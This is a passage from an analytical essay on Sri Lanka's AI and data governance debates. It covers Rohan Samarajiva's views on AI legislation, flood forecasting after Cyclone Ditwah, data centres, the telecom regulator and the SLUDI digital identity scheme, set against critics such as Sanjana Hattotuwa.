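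Sri Lanka has a draft strategy but no AI law. The chairman of its AI advisory committee once promised a white paper on legislation within two to three months, with Singapore and Estonia as models, according to the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka to unveil AI legislative roadmap in coming months*. Estonia is in the EU, so it must apply the AI Act.

These choices don't follow capacity very closely. Chandana credits India's central government with strong technical and policy talent, yet India chose the lighter approach.

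### Whether to legislate before the capacity exists

Chowdhury and Das compare AI laws without institutions to a five-star airport with no road leading to it. Such a law may do more harm than an unused airport, because careful companies pay to comply while careless ones ignore it, and an authority with wide powers and few staff can choose its targets for political reasons. Sri Lanka already has a technology law that worries lawyers, the Online Safety Act. LIRNEasia researcher Sachini Ranasinghe argues, in a column the organisation summarises, that the Act has moved defamation disputes from the civil courts into the criminal justice system and put free expression at risk.

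The argument about cost comes partly from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large American technology companies. In *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), ITIF argues that EU-style digital rules raise compliance costs and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. It calls the spread of these rules "regulatory imperialism", but the term fits poorly because India was free to decline such a law. Sri Lankan exporters must meet the EU Act for their European sales anyway, so copying it would add costs only for products sold at home.

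Others think people need protection now, and Chandana himself says that Sri Lankan hospitals, shops and lenders are already adopting AI. *Sri Lanka's AI National Strategy*, a submission from the international digital rights group Access Now, urges the country to develop and enforce rules that protect human rights. The Daily FT's August 2026 column *Governance and technology* agrees with Samarajiva that rules should suit local conditions, but recommends seeking guidance from places that already have a framework, such as the EU. A government could do both by learning from the EU's law without copying it.

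Weak states may also be more vulnerable to harm from AI. *The AI governance gaps in developing countries*, a forum post, warns that such countries risk "extreme vulnerabilities" as richer ones get better at governing the technology. A ministry that can't hire people to inspect a bank's software will also have trouble noticing that its own welfare software is rejecting the wrong families. The lack of capacity that gives reason to doubt a law will work is therefore also a reason to expect more harm without one.

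Defenders of early legislation can add that capacity often comes only after a law creates a regulator, because a treasury rarely pays for staff at a body that does not exist. The PDPA partly supports them. Fernando (2026) reports in *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027* that by May 2026 the ministry had finished interviews for the level of staff below the director general and expected to need another six to eight months to train people and set up the secretariat. The law did produce a regulator, but more than four years after Parliament passed the law, the regulator was still not ready to enforce it.

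The PDPA also gave citizens a way to press the government. When ministers withdrew the Act's March 2025 start date, a petitioner took them to the Supreme Court. The judges declined to let the case proceed because Parliament had since amended the Act, but directed the government to take prompt steps to implement it. Guidelines would have given the petitioner no deadline to enforce, and the amended Act no longer has one either, since it leaves the start dates to the minister.

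## What he wants governments to do with data and AI

Samarajiva does not seem to have set out a programme for AI policy, but since 2024 he has commented on many of the topics such a programme would cover. He wants governments to forecast floods with AI, equip their regulators properly, keep personal data safe and check whether expensive projects are worth the money.

### Antibiotics and floods

LIRNEasia's *AI for good* (2024) summarises an interview that Samarajiva gave to Sirasa Pathikada, a Sri Lankan television programme, around January 2024. He began by distinguishing narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from general AI, which could do most of what a person can. Both of his main examples of public benefit were uses of narrow AI.

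One was halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at MIT found with machine learning and announced in 2020. They trained a model on about 2,300 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured, then used it to search about 6,000 other compounds. Halicin, which scientists had once studied as a diabetes drug, killed several kinds of bacteria that resist existing antibiotics. Samarajiva called the result promising but said it needed more work.

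The other was Google's flood forecasting on the Ganga in India. Samarajiva said similar work was under way for the Kalu and the Kelani, two rivers that flood the crowded southwest of Sri Lanka.

Google's system combines two models. The first predicts how much water a river will carry each day. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* explains that this model uses forecasts of rain and temperature, along with data on the area's terrain, soil and land cover. It is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier days. This suits rivers because last week's rain affects how much of today's rain the ground can absorb. The model learns from historical records how weather affects river flow, and recent readings from upstream gauges can make a local forecast more accurate.

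The second model predicts which areas will flood and how deep the water will be, according to Axios' *Google's AI-enabled flood forecasting goes global* (2023). It produces a map, so people in Hanwella, upstream on the Kelani, and people in Kolonnawa, on the edge of Colombo, can get different warnings.

Finding halicin and predicting a flood on the Kelani don't require personal data, so a purpose rule like the one in the PDPA would not have prevented either. The uses of AI that Samarajiva praised on television are therefore not the ones he expects data protection law to block. For floods, the obstacles were an irrigation department and a phone network.

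### Cyclone Ditwah

Cyclone Ditwah struck Sri Lanka in late 2025 and killed more than 640 people. In *Telecom networks* (Daily FT, 31 December 2025), Samarajiva wrote that Google had offered its flood model to the Department of Irrigation through LIRNEasia in 2020. Google already had data on the terrain and wanted the department's historical river levels to train the model. LIRNEasia had also recommended cell broadcasting, which sends a warning to every phone in a chosen area, and a standard message format that makes automatic translation easier, but Samarajiva wrote that "sadly, they were not used."

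He was defending his own organisation's advice, but he also questioned whether it would have worked. Sri Lanka may not have had enough automatic gauges, and the storm disabled or disrupted more than 2,000 telecom sites, leaving several districts without service for two to five days. He answers that warnings could have gone out before the water reached the networks downstream. That would help with river floods, but Google's model does not predict landslides, which Ditwah also caused.

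He therefore wants the telecom regulator to require backup power at mobile phone masts, and asks why it did not order companies to share cables in the emergency. Here he wants an existing agency to impose more binding rules on private firms, so he is not opposed to regulation as such.

It is unclear how far Sri Lanka has adopted Google's system since 2020. Samarajiva's column implies that the Department of Irrigation never accepted the offer, but Google's public forecasting site, Flood Hub, credits the department on its pages for gauges on both rivers, *Kelani Ganga* and *Kalu Ganga*. The Kalu page gives warning, danger and extreme levels of 4, 7 and 8, apparently in metres. However, both pages have displayed "No forecast", and neither gives the date coverage began. The department may have shared data without using the forecasts in its own warnings, or it may have joined later.

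Officials do use another system, AWARE, a platform from the International Water Management Institute. CGIAR's *Climate science powers anticipatory action during Cyclone Ditwah* reports that its users include the Disaster Management Centre and the Irrigation Department. In June 2026, the Daily FT's *India to help Sri Lanka build countrywide disaster early warning system* reported plans for a nationwide system with Indian help.

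Flood forecasting also needs much less local capacity than the laws Samarajiva criticises. Google publishes free forecasts, up to seven days ahead, for rivers in more than 150 countries. It has also released the code of its river model, which a national agency can adapt with its own data. Sri Lanka doesn't need to build a model, but it does need people to maintain the gauges, read the forecasts and decide when to tell residents to leave.

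### Data for research

On 7 December 2024, LIRNEasia held a forum in Colombo called "Unlocking Data for Artificial Intelligence in Sri Lanka". According to the Daily FT's *Data, AI, and Sri Lanka's future* (2024), Samarajiva opened it by describing LIRNEasia's work on AI and then moderated a panel on energy. He hypothesised there that poorer households often use less efficient appliances and so face higher costs.

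LIRNEasia had tested this by combining smart meter readings with surveys, and had observed and interviewed more than 4,000 households. Merl Chandana reported that poorer households did spend more because they relied on inefficient appliances. A government that knew this could help them replace old refrigerators instead of subsidising everyone's electricity.

Another speaker, Moinul Zaber of the United Nations University, described how data had corrected a mistaken belief in Bangladesh. Electricity companies there found that customers paid late mainly because they lived far from a payment centre, not simply because they were poor. Online and mobile payment then reduced the arrears considerably.

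Data protection law does matter for meter readings, which are personal data because they can show when people are at home. But speakers on the forum's first panel thought that publicly beneficial projects, such as screening for disease with electronic health records, could work within existing data protection principles, including purpose limitation. They were more optimistic than Samarajiva, who thinks purpose specification will close company data to outsiders.

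Udayanga Hemapala, the top civil servant at the energy ministry, also mentioned regulatory barriers, but only alongside poor data quality, inadequate storage and limited processing. A ministry with those other problems would struggle to give researchers useful data even without regulatory barriers.

### The telecom regulator

In May 2024, Samarajiva criticised a bill that would amend the Sri Lanka Telecommunications Act and give the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission wider powers. His main questions, listed in LIRNEasia's *Our digital future is too important for half-baked legislation* (2024), were whether the bill fixed the commission's structural problems, why it left the rules for appointing and removing members unchanged, and whether the commission could handle the extra work given its record.

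He objected to this local bill for much the same reason as he had to the data protection bill, so his concern about capacity is not confined to laws from Europe.

He proposed withdrawing the bill, consulting the public and redrafting it. He said the existing Act already allowed for consultations and public notices, and the ministry had run them before. Consultation can improve a bill, but it doesn't give a regulator money or staff. There was a lot of consultation on the data protection bill, and its regulator was still hiring years later. His question about appointments matters more, because a minister who can easily remove commissioners can influence their decisions even if they employ many engineers.

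### Data centres and the national AI strategy

In February 2026, President Anura Kumara Dissanayake outlined Sri Lanka's approach to AI at a summit in New Delhi. The Daily FT's *Anura in New Delhi pushes for regional AI strategy* (2026) reported that the strategy will centre on regional integration, infrastructure and regulatory alignment. The president proposed that countries in the region share language datasets, security tools, training and methods for evaluating AI systems.

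Shared evaluation methods would partly address Samarajiva's concern about capacity. A state that can't afford its own specialists in testing language models could use results from a regional body, much as Malta relies on the EU's AI Office. Aligning regulations across countries is harder to reconcile with his view that a law should suit local conditions, although Sri Lanka's conditions are closer to India's or Bangladesh's than to Germany's.

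He disagrees with the government most clearly on infrastructure. Four days after the report on the summit, he wrote in the Daily FT questioning the plan to make Sri Lanka a data centre hub. He compared it with the Lotus Tower, a broadcasting tower in Colombo that the state built partly with a guaranteed Chinese loan of 88.6 million dollars. The tower ended up with no space for transmission, and its income does not cover the debt.

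A data centre needs land, water and a lot of electricity, but it employs few people. A large centre in Bangladesh created only 69 jobs. Building one in Vietnam costs about 6.9 million dollars per megawatt of capacity. At that price, the 500 million rupees (1.6 million dollars) in Sri Lanka's 2026 budget would pay for less than a quarter of a megawatt, though the government is mainly looking for investors rather than planning to build the centres itself.

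His worry about electricity has independent support. CSF's *A Resource Reality Check for Sri Lanka's AI Data Centre Ambition* (2026) estimates that one 100-megawatt centre running around the clock would use about 5% of the country's annual electricity generation, as much as 1.16 million household and religious customers use. Perera (2026), in *Data centres*, reported that the plan was still at the consultation stage at the end of August. More than 25 companies had responded, but grid stability and the price of power were major hurdles. The government was also considering smaller centres and had allocated three billion rupees to AI, cloud computing and data centres.

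Samarajiva also warns that quantum or biological computing could make today's data centres obsolete, which is more speculative than the rest of his argument. A more ordinary risk is that the chips go out of date within a few years and someone has to pay to replace them.

Businesses are already using AI without waiting for a strategy. LIRNEasia reports that Chandana named transport and online retail among the sectors using it, but he gave no percentages. According to a UN economist, 39% of households are offline and women are much less likely than men to use the internet, so the benefits may spread unevenly. Flood warnings by cell broadcast would reach people without an internet connection, as long as they had a phone and a working network. This is a good reason for a government to put them ahead of chatbots and apps.

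### Electoral registers and the digital identity scheme

In July 1983, mobs in Colombo and other towns attacked Tamil homes and businesses and killed hundreds of people, by some estimates as many as 3,000. They found Tamil households using electoral registers. Critics of the Sri Lanka Unique Digital Identity (SLUDI), a planned national identity system, cite this as a reason to be extremely cautious or to stop the scheme.

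Samarajiva replied on 25 September 2026 in the Daily FT article *Is Personally Identifiable Information safe in the hands of the State?*, and also published the argument in Sinhala in The Leader. He writes that the attackers used photocopies of the electoral registers because the elections department did not run on computers in 1983. About 14,000 village-level officials compile the registers, but each covers an area too small to be much use for finding minority households. Election candidates, however, could buy copies for a whole district. Because of a national referendum in December 1982, such copies were in circulation seven months before the attacks.

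He concludes that digitalisation did not contribute to the abuses of 1983. He says it may amplify the risks in future "unless the proper design safeguards are built into the digitalised systems" (quoted in LIRNEasia's summary of the column, Sudusinghe, 2026). Administrative and legal changes, which he calls "analogue complements", must back up these safeguards. With both in place, he adds, digitalisation may reduce the risk of abuse.

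This is plausible, because a digital system can record who looked up which household and block searches that an official has no reason to make, whereas nobody can trace a photocopy. But the history he recounts also supports his critics. By his account, the village lists became dangerous once someone combined them into a district register, and SLUDI would combine records for the whole country. According to the Sunday Times' *New ID to reach citizens by Q3 2026, powering digital economy*, the system will hold face, fingerprint and iris scans. Hiru News reports that it will run alongside a data exchange linking the state's scattered databases.

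### Whether protection must come first

Sanjana Hattotuwa, a Sri Lankan researcher on social media and politics, argues that Sri Lanka is digitalising faster than it is putting the necessary protections in place. In January 2026 he spoke to about 60 local officials, teachers, students and civil society leaders in Moneragala, in the southeast. Hattotuwa (2026) writes in *Digitalisation without rights protections* that none of them knew about the government's 30-billion-rupee digitalisation programme, which includes the identity system. Officials and teachers should be among the first to hear of such a programme, though one meeting can't show how many people nationwide know about it. He adds that no official document on the identity system was online in Sinhala or Tamil, the languages most Sri Lankans speak.

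Hattotuwa connects this to Ditwah, when official warnings in Tamil came up to twelve hours late or not at all. The translation and cell broadcasting that Samarajiva recommends could have helped if the authorities had used them. Hattotuwa also says that phone companies have shared data with the defence ministry for decades and still do. Records like those LIRNEasia used to map poverty can therefore also help a state watch a minority. Samarajiva mostly leaves out this reason to limit their reuse when he argues against purpose specification.

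Hattotuwa wants foreign funders to withhold money until Sri Lanka meets certain conditions. The data protection authority would need staff, money and enforcement powers before anyone collects biometric data. People would need a legal right to refuse a digital identity and use paper instead, and an independent body would need the power to halt the programme. India is paying for much of the system, so the plan depends heavily on whether India is willing to impose such terms.

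In November, he added in the Daily FT's *Concerns on civil liberties, digitalisation, and AI* (2026) that critics tend to examine laws on online safety, counter-terrorism and data protection one at a time. He thinks the danger is greater when officials can combine their powers under several of these laws.

In his September column, Samarajiva replies to critics of SLUDI in general, and he does not seem to have answered Hattotuwa by name. He agrees that "caution is essential" and that the scheme needs legal safeguards. He and Hattotuwa differ over timing. Hattotuwa would hold back the scheme until the safeguards work, while Samarajiva wants people to weigh the trade-offs "before hitting the brakes".

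Samarajiva's earlier argument about capacity supports Hattotuwa. In 2021 Samarajiva wrote that Sri Lanka was unlikely to fund a data protection authority properly. If he was right, the country is also unlikely to provide all the administrative and legal support that he now says a digital identity needs. He could answer that safeguards in the software need fewer inspectors, but somebody outside the ministry still has to read the access logs and punish officials who misuse the system.

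In June, a report published by the Parliament of Sri Lanka (2026) described the privacy safeguards as "well underway" and promised a national rollout by the third quarter. The date has since slipped. In August, a deputy minister expected the first credentials in 2026 and full implementation by August 2027. At the end of September, Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Eyes End-of-Year Digital ID Pilot Amid Ongoing India Funding Discussions* (2026) reported that the government still hoped to begin a pilot before the end of the year. If it does, the pilot will start before the PDPA's duties on controllers take effect.
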